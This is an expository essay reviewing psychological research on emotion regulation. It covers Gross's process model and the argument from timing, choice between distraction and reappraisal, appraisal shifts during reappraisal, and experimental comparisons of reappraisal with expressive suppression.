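Gross's reasons for expecting more from reappraisal than from suppression run as follows.

1. An emotion unfolds over time, from a situation to a full response.
2. Different strategies enter this sequence at different points.
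3. A strategy that enters earlier can prevent more of the response.
4. Reappraisal enters before the response has fully developed, and suppression enters afterwards.
5. So reappraisal should weaken the whole response, including the feeling, whereas suppression should mainly change what other people see, and at a greater cost.

Hiding an emotion takes repeated effort. A man who decides that an acquaintance's nasty comment was a sign of insecurity may feel pity instead of anger. If he is angry and wants to look calm, he has to keep hiding the anger for as long as it lasts. Gross and colleagues expected this to use up mental resources he needs for the conversation and to make him feel inauthentic.

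Emotions take time to develop, but some take very little. Gross accepts that people recoil from a snake almost automatically, whereas they may get angry about a belittling remark only after working out what it meant. They therefore have time to reappraise the remark before the anger develops, but have time to reappraise the snake before recoiling only if they were expecting it.

Gross doesn't claim that intervening earlier in an emotion is always better. If it were, distraction would work better than reappraisal, because the model puts attention before meaning, and avoiding the situation would work better still. He points out that a shy person who avoids social situations gets relief now but may end up isolated. The case for reappraisal therefore has to rest partly on something other than timing, such as the chance that a new interpretation will still help when the situation recurs.

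Comparing reappraisal with suppression doesn't isolate timing either, because reappraisal aims to change what people feel and suppression aims to change what they show. In Gross's test, people watched a film of an arm amputation. He asked one group to think about the film so that they would feel nothing, and another to hide their reactions. Only the first group reported less disgust than viewers given no special instructions, which may be because it was the only group trying to feel less.

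### Starting after the emotion has begun

A better test of timing keeps the strategy the same and varies when people begin to use it. In *Better Late Than Never?* (Sheppes and Meiran, 2007), volunteers watched a sad film and began to distract themselves or to reappraise either earlier or later in the film. Distraction reduced sadness even when it began late, but reappraisal worked less well with a late start.

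A strategy that starts late has less time to work. If the student's fear would last ten minutes at a constant level, starting after one minute could prevent at most 90 per cent of it, and starting after six minutes at most 40 per cent. But this is equally true of distraction and reappraisal, so lost time can't explain why reappraisal suffered more. A more likely explanation is that a sad interpretation becomes harder to replace once a person has built it up. Petter, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion Regulation, Fast or Slow*, describe a difference between the two strategies that would produce this result. People can distract themselves by thinking about anything, but to reappraise they have to think about the upsetting event, and the new thought competes directly with the old one.

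In *Divergent Cognitive Costs for Online Forms of Reappraisal and Distraction* (2008), Sheppes and Meiran reported that people who started reappraising late, partway through a film, did worse afterwards on a test of self-control in which they had to name the ink colour of words that spelled other colours. This is some evidence against the view that reappraisal takes little mental effort. However, after-effects of this kind have been hard to reproduce. In 2016 more than 20 laboratories tried to reproduce one with a different self-control task and found little sign of it.

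In ordinary life, people often start regulating an emotion late, because they usually decide to calm down when they notice that they are upset. Even in the picture task, where the instruction comes first, participants have to see what a picture shows before they can reinterpret it, and their facial muscles can react within a second.

### The extended model

In 2015 Gross extended the model to cover how people come to regulate their emotions. Its basic unit is the valuation cycle, in which a person perceives the world, compares it with a state she wants and acts on the difference. *Foundations and Extensions for the Extended Model*, a commentary on the proposal, describes this as a control loop. A thermostat works the same way, comparing a room's temperature with a setting and turning on the heat if the room is too cold.

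The student perceives that the exam is tomorrow and that she has barely revised. She wants to pass, and the gap between her situation and this goal frightens her. In a second cycle, she perceives that she is frightened, compares this with how she would like to feel and tries to reduce the difference. Riediger and Luong (2015) describe the emotion produced by the first-level cycle as the input to a second-level cycle.

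The second-level cycle has several stages. Matthews, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the determinants of emotion regulation choice*, distinguish four.

1. **Identification.** The student notices that she is more frightened than she wants to be.
2. **Selection.** She decides whether to do anything about it and, if so, which of the strategies she knows to use. According to Petter and colleagues, this involves estimating how well each would work and how hard it would be.
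3. **Implementation.** She turns the strategy into a particular thought or action. If she has chosen reappraisal, she still has to find something to tell herself, perhaps that the exam will go better than she expects.
4. **Monitoring.** She checks whether she feels calmer, and carries on, switches to another strategy or stops.

The picture task tests little more than implementation, because the experimenter has already decided that the participant should feel less emotion and has chosen the strategy. The other stages help explain why people who are good at reappraisal may seldom use it. They may not notice their anxiety until it is severe, or reappraisal may not occur to them. More practice at reinterpreting photographs would not help much with either problem.

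Gross's answer to the problem of late starts is that the cycles repeat. The student's fear becomes part of her situation, and she appraises that situation again, so a reappraisal that comes too late for one cycle can still come early in the next. "Early" now refers to a place in the cycle rather than the time since she first thought of the exam.

This is a sensible description of a fear that lasts all evening, but it makes the timing argument less precise, because every strategy, including suppression, comes before some later cycle. If the student keeps a calm face, her friend may stop asking what is wrong, which changes her next situation. To predict whether reappraisal ten minutes into her fear would work better than suppression in the first minute, we would need to know how long a cycle lasts and how much of the response carries over into the next. Gross's model doesn't specify either.

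### Whether regulation is a separate process

Both versions of the model separate the process that produces an emotion from the process that changes it. Constructionists doubt that these are two different processes. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and a leading constructionist, argues that the brain makes each emotion by using concepts learned from experience to interpret sensations from the body and the surroundings. Suppose the student's heart is pounding outside the exam hall. With one concept she experiences this as dread, and with another as being keyed up to perform. If she ends up keyed up, it is hard to say whether she has regulated her dread or generated a different emotion, because the same kind of interpretation produces both.

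In *Emotion Generation and Emotion Regulation: One or Two Depends on Your Point of View* (2011), Gross and Barrett argue that whether generating an emotion and regulating it are separate processes depends on one's theory of emotion. They are easy to separate if an event triggers a ready-made response, such as fear, which the person then tries to control, but not if the person is interpreting all the time.

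Gross nevertheless wants to keep the distinction between generating an emotion and regulating it. In *Emotion Generation and Emotion Regulation: A Distinction We Should Make (Carefully)* (2011), he, Sheppes and Heather Urry argued that regulation requires a goal of changing the emotion. This fits well with the extended model, in which generation and regulation are both valuation but differ in what the person is evaluating. It also means that overlapping brain activity would not refute his view.

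A person's goal distinguishes cases that otherwise look the same. Two students may both revise until midnight, one to pass an exam and the other to calm down. Gross, Richards and John count studying to pass as coping, and reserve "emotion regulation" for efforts to influence emotions. Parkinson, in *Pushing (and Pulling) the Boundaries of Emotion Regulation*, warns that such a definition invites boundary disputes because some of what it covers shares important features with what it leaves out.

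Reappraisal has the same difficulty. If the student learns that the exam won't count towards her degree, her fear may fall because she sees the exam differently, although she wasn't trying to feel better. If she tells herself the same thing for comfort, her appraisal may change in the same way, but this counts as reappraisal because she was trying to change how she felt. Researchers could not distinguish the two cases by measuring her appraisal. In experiments, they avoid this problem by telling participants what goal to pursue, but outside the laboratory they have to find out what the person was trying to do.

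Barrett's objection is a more serious problem for the argument from timing. That argument works only if there is a point at which the response has developed, so that reappraisal can come before it and suppression after it. If people interpret their situation continuously, the difference between early and late regulation becomes a matter of degree.

### Choosing between distraction and reappraisal

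The selection stage of the extended model raises the question of when people would choose to reappraise without being told to. Sheppes and colleagues (2011), in *Emotion-Regulation Choice*, studied this with a procedure that many laboratories have since copied. Participants learn both distraction and reappraisal, then choose between them for each of a series of unpleasant stimuli, some mild and some intense. The three original experiments used either upsetting pictures or unpredictable electric shocks. Participants tended to prefer reappraisal when the intensity was low and distraction when it was high. In a review, Sheppes and Levin (2013) report that both preferences persisted in a follow-up experiment that offered people large sums to choose the other strategy.

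Most people shift toward distraction as emotional intensity rises. In *Flexible emotion regulatory selection when coping with COVID-19-related threats during quarantine* (2021), participants read threatening sentences about the pandemic, and 65 of the 75 (87 per cent) chose distraction more often for the intense sentences than for the mild ones. Petter and colleagues, relying on a review by Matthews and colleagues, count 51 replications of this effect, with an average correlation of 0.61. That is large for psychology, but results vary widely between studies. Two studies by Birk and Bonanno, with 90 and 95 participants, found correlations of 0.71 and 0.12.

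When people can choose only between distraction and reappraisal, choosing one more often means choosing the other less often. *Depletion Effects Reduce the Preference for Distraction (but Not Reappraisal)* (2025) included a third option, simply watching. These are the participants' average choices in a session with no tiring task beforehand.

| Choice | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
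| Distraction | 34% | 46% |
| Reappraisal | 40% | 38% |
| Just watching | 26% | 16% |

At high intensity, participants distracted themselves more often and did nothing less often, while their use of reappraisal hardly changed. The difference between distraction and reappraisal was not statistically reliable at either intensity. A single experiment with about 50 people can't overturn the earlier results, but it suggests that some of the apparent shift away from reappraisal may come from forcing people to choose between two strategies when they would have left the milder feelings alone.

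According to Sheppes, people choose between distraction and reappraisal by weighing the benefits of each against its drawbacks. Distraction works quickly and takes little thought, even when the emotion is strong. Reappraisal takes longer and may fail if the person can't find a satisfying interpretation, but it can help later. Petter et al. give the example of a difficult colleague. Thinking about something else will get someone through the afternoon, but the colleague will provoke the same reaction tomorrow. A better understanding of his behaviour might prevent that.

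In the 2025 experiment, people chose distraction less often after a depleting task, and their preference for reappraisal did not fall. If effort mattered most, tired people should have chosen distraction more often. Either the task didn't tire them in the relevant way, or distraction takes more effort than it does in Sheppes's account.

People's choices don't by themselves show which strategy works better. Petter and colleagues turned Sheppes's account into equations, and their simulated choices matched the laboratory pattern. But this match is weak evidence for the account, because they built the model to explain that pattern and assumed that people on average pick the best strategy for the conditions in which they learned to regulate their emotions.

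Shafir, Thiruchselvam and colleagues (2016), in *Neural processing of emotional-intensity predicts emotion regulation choice*, also measured the brain's response, using the late positive potential (LPP), a slow brain wave that is larger for emotionally significant pictures. According to a summary in *Distraction and Expressive Suppression Strategies*, a larger wave was associated with later choosing distraction. For intense pictures, distraction then reduced both the wave and reported arousal more than reappraisal did. This supports the view that distraction brings more short-term relief from very upsetting pictures. A smaller wave would be expected if people had stopped thinking about the picture, so it doesn't show that they had come to terms with it.

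It is also unclear whether strong emotion makes people worse at reappraising or whether intense pictures are harder to reinterpret. A woman crying outside a church might be at a wedding, but a photograph of a severed hand has few positive interpretations. Suri, Sheppes and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Regulation Choice*, separated these two factors and found that people's choices depended strongly on how easily a situation could be reappraised, even after controlling for intensity. Intensity may still matter in its own right. The 2011 experiment with electric shocks helps to test this because a strong shock can be interpreted in about as many ways as a weak one, although a weak shock is easier to think of as a tickle.

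If strong emotion is the obstacle to reappraisal, people should distract themselves first and reappraise once they are calmer. If they can't think of another way to look at the situation, waiting won't help much, and they need someone to suggest one.

All 51 replications took place in the laboratory. Petter and colleagues describe the results as less clear outside the laboratory, where people are not limited to two strategies. *Emotion regulation strategy usage in a quasi naturalistic context* (2023) also warns that these experiments often leave out features of everyday regulation. For example, a student panicking the night before her exam can phone a friend, go for a run or revise, and may do all three before trying to see the exam differently.

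## What changes when a situation is reappraised

The student can reappraise her exam in several ways. She might decide that the questions will be easier than she feared. She might picture herself in ten years, when nobody will ask about the grade. Or she might decide that a night's sleep matters more to her than getting the top grade. Any of these could calm her, so a lower fear rating wouldn't show which one she had used.

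### Kinds and tactics

Researchers commonly distinguish reinterpretation from distancing. Reinterpretation means giving events a different meaning, cause or outcome. For example, someone who sees people crying outside a church might think of them as wedding guests instead of mourners. A person using distancing can still think of them as mourners but views the scene from a detached, later or outside standpoint, perhaps that of a reporter covering the funeral.

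Distancing may combine two changes. An event can seem further away in time or space, and a person can think about it more abstractly, as "a setback" instead of "the email I opened on the bus". *Emotional Appraisal, Psychological Distance and Construal Level* (2023) argues that these changes are partly separable and can affect emotion differently.

McRae, Ciesielski and Gross (2012), in *Unpacking cognitive reappraisal*, divided reappraisal more finely by sorting participants' reports of how they had reappraised unpleasant pictures into eight tactics. The table applies these tactics to an invented case, a man whose job application has just been rejected.

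| Tactic | What the applicant might tell himself | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding advantages | "At least I won't have to move." | The goals he weighs the rejection against |
| Downplaying the severity | "It was one opening among dozens." | How much he thinks he has lost |
| Challenging reality | "They meant this email for someone else." | Whether he thinks they rejected him |
| Imagining a better future | "Something better will come up by spring." | What he expects to follow |
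| Recalling his own agency | "I've coped with worse." | What he thinks he can handle |
| Distancing | "In five years I'll have forgotten this." | Either his goals or his view of the loss |
| Looking for a practical solution | "I'll ask what was missing and get the certificate." | What he thinks he can do about it |
| Acceptance | "This is part of looking for work." | Often the goal of never failing |

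The last column uses a distinction from Uusberg, Taxer and colleagues (2019). *Reappraising Reappraisal* proposes that reappraisal works by changing how a person's construal of a situation compares with their goals. The appraisal can shift because the person construes the situation differently (reconstrual) or because they weigh it against different goals (repurposing).

This division isn't the same as the one between reinterpretation and distancing. Finding an advantage in the rejection counts as reinterpretation because it gives the rejection a new meaning, but that meaning comes from a goal the applicant hadn't been thinking about. *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing* describes similar cases, in which people come to believe that a misfortune has taught them patience or shown them which relationships matter. Distancing can involve either kind of change. When the applicant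 imagines looking back in five years, he may care less about this job, or he may realize that it was one of fifty applications.

A list of tactics also depends on who sorts them and what material they use. In *Data-driven classification of interpersonal reappraisals reveals eight distinct reappraisal strategies*, Herderich, Li and Goldenberg used software to group sentences from about 1,500 reappraisals that people had written for strangers. They also ended up with eight types, but several, such as humour and validation, have no obvious counterpart in the table. Validation usually means telling people that their reaction makes sense, which arguably changes neither the construal nor the goals.

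### What can shift

An appraisal has several dimensions, and a reappraisal may move some of them while leaving the rest alone. Five come up repeatedly in this research:

- Relevance is how much the rejection bears on anything the applicant wants.
- Congruence is how far it helps or hinders what he wants.
- Controllability is how much he can do about it.
- Accountability is who he thinks is responsible.
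- Certainty is how sure he is of what has happened or what will follow.

Uusberg and colleagues describe each reappraisal as a change vector, which is a list of how far each dimension moved. Suppose that the applicant rates his situation from 0 to 10, giving 9 for relevance, 1 for congruence, 2 for control, 8 for the hiring panel's responsibility and 7 for his certainty that other firms will reject him too. He then reminds himself that 400 people applied for the one post, and his ratings become 9, 3, 2, 4 and 3. The vector is (0, +2, 0, −4, −4). We would expect him to feel much less angry with the panel and less afraid of the next application, but still disappointed, because he wanted the job as much as before. (These ratings are invented.)

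The vector doesn't show how his appraisal changed. Congruence could have risen two points because he thought the rejection did less damage, or because he had started to judge it against a goal it didn't obstruct.

### A rejected application in numbers

A simpler invented example shows the two routes separately. Suppose distress equals the importance of the goal (0 to 1) multiplied by the perceived setback (0 to 10). The applicant gives the job an importance of 0.9. He takes the rejection to mean that nobody in his field will hire him, which he perceives as a setback of 8.

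| What he does | Importance | Perceived setback | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Reconstrual: decides that he lacked one certificate this firm needed | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Repurposing: decides that this career matters less to him than time with his children | 0.4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Suppression: keeps a straight face at dinner | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 |

Suppression changes neither quantity, so his distress stays at 7.2 however calm he looks. Reconstrual and repurposing reduce it by about the same amount, since the difference between 3.6 and 3.2 is too small to detect reliably with a distress rating.

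New information would show whether he had relied on reconstrual or repurposing. If a friend at the firm told him that the panel thought he was in the wrong profession, reconstrual would fail, and his rating of the setback would return to 8 and his distress to 7.2. The news would change nothing if he had relied on repurposing, because he already thought the setback was that bad. A vacancy at another firm would also show the difference. He should apply more eagerly if he had relied on reconstrual, which leaves the importance of the career at 0.9, than if he had relied on repurposing, which lowers it to 0.4.

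People may not actually multiply the two quantities when they appraise a situation, and the quantities may not be independent. Someone who decides he never much wanted the job may also come to think that losing it did little harm.

### Ratings before and after

Several recent studies have asked people to rate appraisal dimensions as well as feelings. In *Appraisal Shifts During Reappraisal*, Uusberg, Yih and colleagues (2023) asked 437 students to imagine reliving a recent distressing event. The students rated their appraisals and emotions, reappraised the event to feel less negative about it, and rated both again. Shifts along ten appraisal dimensions statistically accounted for 19 to 49 per cent of the change in feeling, depending on the emotion. At least half of the change in every emotion came from something else, or from shifts in appraisal that the ratings were too crude to detect.

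In the second study, 168 people rated emotional events over a week, first within an hour of each event and again that evening, when they also reported how they had regulated their emotions. When they had reappraised, appraisal shifts accounted for between 22 and 46 per cent of the change in emotion. The shifts mattered less when people had used another strategy or when their feelings had changed without any regulation. This difference is the paper's strongest evidence that appraisal shifts are more than a by-product of feeling better, since a by-product should have mattered as much whatever had improved people's mood.

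Uusberg and colleagues also found typical combinations of shifts, four among the students and six in the diary study. Two of the six resembled combinations found among the students. Each dimension was part of at least one combination but not all of them, so a researcher who asked only whether people felt more in control, for example, would miss many reappraisals.

If shifts in appraisal produce the change in emotion, specific shifts should accompany specific emotional changes. *Unpacking Reappraisal*, an online study with 510 participants, tested this with four illustrated stories designed to make people feel either good or bad, and either stirred up or subdued. Shifts in congruence accompanied changes in how good or bad people felt, while shifts in relevance and controllability accompanied changes in how stirred up they felt.

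The link with congruence is weaker evidence than it looks, because "this goes against what I want" and "I feel bad about this" are nearly the same answer. The link between relevance and feeling stirred up is better evidence, since a general tendency to give rosier answers wouldn't obviously produce it.

In *Not Just for Tough Times*, Krajuškina, Naar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use reappraisal to feel more positive about negative, neutral and positive pictures. In the first study, 158 participants rated their feelings and appraisals with and without reappraising. In the second, 70 more did the same task while the researchers recorded their brain waves and facial muscle activity. Reappraisal improved feelings about all three kinds of picture, and the improvement was related to changes in how people appraised the pictures, particularly their congruence and relevance. More appraisal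 dimensions changed for neutral and positive pictures than for negative ones. One possible reason is that an unpleasant picture has an obvious problem that people can imagine being solved, whereas they have to invent a whole situation to feel good about a neutral picture, such as a photograph of a chair.

### What came first

None of these studies shows that the appraisals changed before the emotions did. Participants rated both at the same points, so the data fit several explanations. A student may have seen her quarrel with a friend differently and then felt better. She may have felt better for some other reason and then judged the quarrel less harshly. Or she may have given the answers she thought the researchers wanted, which is called a demand effect. The mediation analysis assumes that the appraisals changed first and can't test it, as is also the case with cognitive therapy and belief.

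More frequent ratings would help establish the order of events, although asking someone every 20 seconds who is to blame for the quarrel might make her reappraise it. Researchers could instead control the appraisal directly by giving people a new interpretation or a new goal.

In *The Electrocortical Effects of Repurposing and Reconstrual on the Regulation of Disgust*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both strategies with 31 students and 96 disgusting pictures. Each picture came with a sentence that offered a reconstrual, a repurposing or an unpleasant description, and students then rated the picture from 1 to 9. Average disgust was 5.73 after the unpleasant descriptions, 5.12 after reconstrual and 4.97 after repurposing. Disgust did not differ reliably between reconstrual and repurposing, but repurposing produced slightly more pleasure (4.00 against 3.74) and a smaller late positive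 potential (LPP).

This design is stronger than comparing people who happened to reappraise differently, because the researchers chose the sentences. But it is hard to change only the goals, as one of their examples shows. For a picture of a hand with red spots, the reconstrual sentence described the spots as fading marks on healing skin, and the repurposing sentence described them as a traveller's tattoos of the islands he had conquered. Someone who imagines tattoos has changed what she takes the spots to be, which is reconstrual by Wang and colleagues' definition. A purer repurposing would still treat the spots as a rash but change what the viewer wants from it, as when a medical student is pleased to see a textbook case before an exam. If many of the 96 pictures had sentences like the one about tattoos, the experiment mostly compared mild reconstruals with fanciful ones.

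### Readings that people don't believe

Most people would expect a new interpretation to help only as far as the person believes it. The rejected-application example can express this. Let *p* be the probability that the applicant gives to the milder reading, in which he merely lacked a certificate. The perceived setback is then

4*p* + 8(1 − *p*).

If he is 75 per cent sure of the milder reading, the setback is 5 and his distress is 4.5. At 25 per cent, his distress is 6.3. If he doesn't believe it at all, his distress stays at 7.2.

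Results from picture experiments don't fit this well. In the second experiment in *Role of Creativity in the Effectiveness of Cognitive Reappraisal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2017), 45 people judged 946 ready-made reappraisals of unpleasant pictures. One picture showed vomit in a toilet; in one reappraisal, this was leftover pumpkin that a mother had poured away after a Halloween party. Reappraisals were rated more effective if they fitted the scene, but creativity predicted those ratings more strongly. The judges had no reason to think the pumpkin story was true. Apparently, imagining a better scene can help even without believing in it, at least when the scene is a photograph.

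There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The judges rated how much a sentence *could* improve someone's feelings, not how anyone felt. Wu and colleagues had also already removed sentences that plainly didn't suit the picture, so fit had less chance to matter.

The tactic of challenging reality, such as telling oneself that a photograph is staged, provides weaker evidence. Vlasenko, Hayutin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do People Use Reappraisal?*, found that participants used it more often than other tactics, both when told to reappraise and when they did so spontaneously. But in McRae and colleagues' earlier study, people who used it gained less positive feeling from reappraising. They may not have believed what they told themselves, though there are other possible explanations. Deciding that an injury is only make-up removes a victim without adding anything pleasant, so even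 someone who was convinced would probably gain less. Participants also chose their own tactics, and may have used this one when they couldn't find a better way to reappraise a picture.

Few studies have directly tested whether belief matters. I doubt that studies using photographs can settle the question, because viewers know nothing else about the scene and have nothing at stake in it.

The applicant knows a good deal about himself and his field, and every later interview gives him more evidence. Cognitive therapists ask patients to test their new beliefs to gather similar evidence.

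### Finding another reading

People have to think of a new interpretation before they can believe it. The Reappraisal Inventiveness Test measures how many interpretations a person can produce. In one scenario, someone comes home to a filthy kitchen that a roommate had promised to clean before guests arrive. In the procedure described in *High avoidance and low approach motivation affect cognitive reappraisal generation*, participants picture the scene for 20 seconds and then have three minutes to say aloud as many anger-reducing ideas as they can.

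People reappraising a situation mostly look for another explanation. *Humorous cognitive reappraisal* analysed 1,087 answers and found that participants produced an average of 3.94 alternative explanations and 1.26 ways of turning a disadvantage into an advantage. Each of the other common types averaged less than one answer per participant, including comparisons with something worse, which averaged 0.52.

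Having more ideas doesn't seem to make people better at calming down. Herderich and colleagues cite two studies that found no effect of inventiveness on success. They also report an experiment that offered some participants bonuses of up to 150 per cent for good reappraisals. Its results suggest that success depends more on skill than on effort.

*Sometimes Less Is More* suggests why variety may not help. Its two samples had 158 and 70 participants, as did those in the study by Krajuškina and colleagues. People's appraisals of different pictures became less varied when they reappraised, and those whose appraisals narrowed most also improved most. They may have reused one or two helpful ways of looking at things. However, ratings also become more alike when they all move towards the pleasant end of a scale, so successful reappraisal could have caused some of the narrowing.

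More creative reappraisals might work better, even if producing a larger number doesn't help, but the evidence depends on who judges creativity. In the first experiment by Wu and colleagues, 30 students reappraised 25 pictures aloud and rated the reappraisals they considered more creative as more effective (a correlation of 0.44). When eight graduate students with relevant training judged creativity instead, its correlation with effectiveness fell to 0.07, which was not statistically reliable. The participants rated 31.9 per cent of their own reappraisals as highly creative, and the graduate students agreed with them on 0.5 per cent. Participants who liked a reappraisal may have rated it highly for both creativity and effectiveness.

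Some situations offer few ways to reappraise them. Uusberg and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of flexibility, which depend on how many construals could explain the situation and how many goals it could serve. A job applicant who receives a form rejection letter can explain it in many ways. If the hiring panel sends a page of detailed criticism instead, few explanations are plausible, though he can still decide that he wants something else from life. He may not be able to do that if he needs the job to keep his visa.

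Ford and Troy (2019) argue that people often try to reappraise and fail. In a diary study they describe, nearly half of those who tried to reappraise their most stressful events of the day rated their success below the midpoint of the scale. They also report laboratory studies in which between a third and a half of participants felt worse when they reappraised than when they responded naturally. But mood ratings fluctuate, so about half of the participants would feel worse by chance even if reappraisal had no effect.

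Repeatedly failing to reappraise may do harm. Among Latinx people in the United States who perceived a lot of racial oppression, those who tried more often to reappraise had more symptoms of depression, while among those who perceived little, frequent attempts were associated with fewer symptoms. One possible explanation is that there are few believable ways to reinterpret oppression, so looking for them turns into brooding. Ford and Troy suggest that a successful reappraisal may also feel like a betrayal of one's own experience. The data don't show which explanation is correct, or rule out that people with more symptoms try harder to feel better.

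### Reciting a sentence and seeing it differently

Suppose two rejected applicants tell a researcher, "It was one opening among dozens," and both lower their distress rating from 7 to 4. One now sees the rejection that way. The other has repeated the sentence all morning and still thinks his career is over.

*What Parts of Reappraisal Make Us Feel Better?* (2022) separates generating a reappraisal from implementing it, and leaves open when emotion changes. The man who only recites a reappraisal has generated it but not implemented it. His lower rating could still come from distraction or a demand effect. Asking him how serious the setback was wouldn't necessarily show whether he had implemented the reappraisal, since he can answer by paraphrasing the sentence he recited.

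A better question would be about something the sentence doesn't mention. A man who really thinks he lost one opening among dozens should rate his chances at the next firm higher than before and be less inclined to retrain for another career. A man who only recites the sentence should answer much as he would have on the morning the letter came. When he stops reciting, his distress should return without any new event.

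Bad news should also affect the two men differently. If they learn that the other firms have stopped hiring, the one who had taken comfort in those openings should become upset again. The reciter never believed in them, so the news should upset him less. A participant who wants to please the researcher could work out how a convinced man would answer each of these questions, but this gets harder the further the questions are from the sentence he rehearsed.

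## Reappraisal compared with suppression

A third rejected applicant might use suppression, keeping a straight face at dinner while he still thinks his career is over. His family couldn't tell him apart from the applicant who now sees the rejection as one lost opening among dozens.

Researchers compare reappraisal with suppression more than with any other strategy, partly because both can make a person look calm, though for different reasons. Gross and John (2003) illustrate reappraisal with an applicant who treats an admissions interview as a chance to find out how much she likes the school, and suppression with a card player who keeps a poker face but is no less pleased with his great hand.

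Suppression is often sensible or kind. Gross and colleagues interviewed 91 young adults, including a student who had received a very good grade for a paper he hadn't worked on much, while his roommate had worked and done badly. The student hid his delight and put on a sad face. Suppression appeared in 19 of the 91 episodes described in the interviews, and 98 per cent of the 91 took place in front of other people.

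### The amputation film

In *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, Gross (1998) compared the two strategies by showing three short silent films to 120 undergraduates individually. The first was an abstract display that let them get used to the laboratory. The second showed the treatment of burn victims, and everyone simply watched it. Students later assigned to different groups reacted similarly to this film, so any differences in their reactions to the third probably came from the instructions.

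The third film was 64 seconds long and showed the amputation of an arm in close-up. Gross randomly assigned 40 students to each of three instructions:

- **Watch.** These students heard the same instructions as before.
- **Reappraise.** These students tried to be detached and to think about the technical side of the operation, so that they would feel nothing.
- **Suppress.** These students tried to behave so that nobody watching them could tell that they felt anything.

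All three groups were asked to watch carefully. Coders who didn't know the instructions rated the students' faces and movements from hidden video and found no group looked away or covered their eyes more than the others. The students rated their disgust from 0 to 8 on a form that also listed 15 other feelings. Sensors recorded their bodily responses, including the pulse in a finger, which shrinks when the sympathetic nervous system narrows the blood vessels. The table gives average changes from baseline during the film.

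| Measure | Reappraise | Watch | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disgust | 0.82 | 2.30 | 0.35 |
| Visible emotional intensity | 1.03 | 2.27 | 0.45 |
| Finger pulse amplitude | −2.70 | −3.25 | −6.08 |
| Skin conductance | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Body movement | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Time between heartbeats (milliseconds) | 38.27 | 33.81 | 32.61 |

Reappraisal and suppression both made students look much less disgusted, but only reappraisal reliably lowered the disgust they reported, by about half a standard deviation compared with just watching. Gross does not report directly comparing the reappraisal and suppression groups on this rating, so the evidence that reappraisal relieves disgust better than suppression is indirect.

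Suppressors had a smaller finger pulse, colder fingers and higher skin conductance than watchers. The skin conductance result is the least certain. Gross used a one-sided test because he expected the direction from three earlier studies, and his averages and standard deviations imply that the difference would have narrowly missed significance on the usual two-sided test.

This experiment supports the claim, often made in textbook summaries, that suppression arouses the body, but not the accompanying claim that reappraisal calms it. Gross had predicted that reappraisers would respond less physically than watchers, but the two groups did not differ reliably on any of the five measures. Heart rate and movement during the film did not distinguish any of the three groups. While hearing their instructions, both reappraisers and suppressors showed more sympathetic activity than watchers, apparently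 because they were bracing themselves.

Gross offers two explanations for the missing physical effect. Reappraisal may change feelings and behaviour without changing the body's response, or a film of an amputation may be too powerful for a one-minute attempt at detachment. A milder film or more detailed instructions might have given a different result.

The students probably also mixed the strategies. Afterwards they rated how hard they had tried not to feel anything, and how much they had felt emotions but hidden them. Reappraisers scored higher on the first question and suppressors on the second, but the two groups differed from each other much less than from the watchers. On trying not to feel anything, the *t* statistic (the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty) was 8.8 for reappraisers against watchers and 2.2 for reappraisers against suppressors. Some suppressors must also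 have tried to change what they felt, which would make the two strategies look more alike than they are.

### Whether suppression leaves the feeling alone

Gross and his colleague Robert Levenson also studied suppression during sad, amusing, and neutral films. Suppression raised sympathetic activity during the sad and amusing films but not during the neutral one, when participants had only things like yawns and lip-biting to hold back. Gross concludes that the arousal comes from the conflict between an urge to express something and the effort to stop it, rather than from keeping a still face.

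Earlier experiments were less consistent. In one from 1981, people who kept a neutral face during pleasant and unpleasant films became less aroused than people who reacted naturally. Gross points out that the study combined skin conductance and heart rate into a single score, and that only the suppressors knew about the camera. In another experiment, people waiting for a painful shock were calmer when they hid their reactions. Gross suggests that hiding pain may differ from hiding emotion. This is possible, but he proposed it only after seeing the result.

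Suppressing amusement made people feel less amused, but suppressing sadness didn't make them less sad. *Do Expressive Suppression and Cognitive Reappraisal Affect Memory?* (Greenaway, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a much larger set of four experiments. In each, about 1,200 people looked at pictures with instructions to suppress, reappraise or do neither. Suppression lowered positive feeling by 0.08 and 0.21 standard deviations with pleasant pictures, but the paper reports no reliable drop in negative feeling with unpleasant ones.

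In *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?*, Jones, Isaacowitz and Ayduk did find that participants reported less negative emotion when they suppressed than when they responded naturally, though reappraisal worked better than suppression. Each participant used different strategies at different times and so served as their own control. According to PsyPost's *Expressive suppression can effectively reduce negative emotions under specific conditions*, suppression reduced negative emotion for mild, moderate and intense pictures.

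Comparing people with themselves removes the large differences between individuals, so Jones and colleagues could detect effects that Gross would have missed with 40 students in a group. But it also lets participants see what the experiment is comparing. Someone who has just rated a picture after reacting naturally may think they are expected to give a lower rating after suppressing. If suppression does relieve bad feelings a little, the two strategies differ only in how much they help, and a lower rating is even weaker evidence that someone used reappraisal.

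### Results from 306 comparisons

In 2012, Webb, Miles and Sheeran combined 306 experimental comparisons in a meta-analysis, *Dealing with feeling*. They expressed each result as *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Cognitive change, the family that includes reappraisal, had an average effect of 0.36, meaning that about 64 per cent of people using it would do better than the average person in the comparison group. The average effect was 0.16 for response modulation and 0.00 for attentional deployment.

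Those averages conceal large differences within each family.

| Family | Strategy | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional deployment | Distraction | 0.27 |
| | Concentrating on the feeling or its cause | −0.26 |
| Cognitive change | Reappraising the situation | 0.36 |
| | Taking another perspective | 0.45 |
| | Reappraising the emotional response itself | 0.23 |
| Response modulation | Suppressing expression | 0.32 |
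| | Suppressing the feeling | −0.04 |
| | Suppressing thoughts of the event | −0.12 |

Attentional deployment had an average effect of zero, largely because the benefit of distraction offset the harm of concentration. Taking another perspective had the largest effect, and it includes the detached viewing that Gross asked for in 1998. An example of reappraising the emotional response is telling oneself that it is normal to be nervous.

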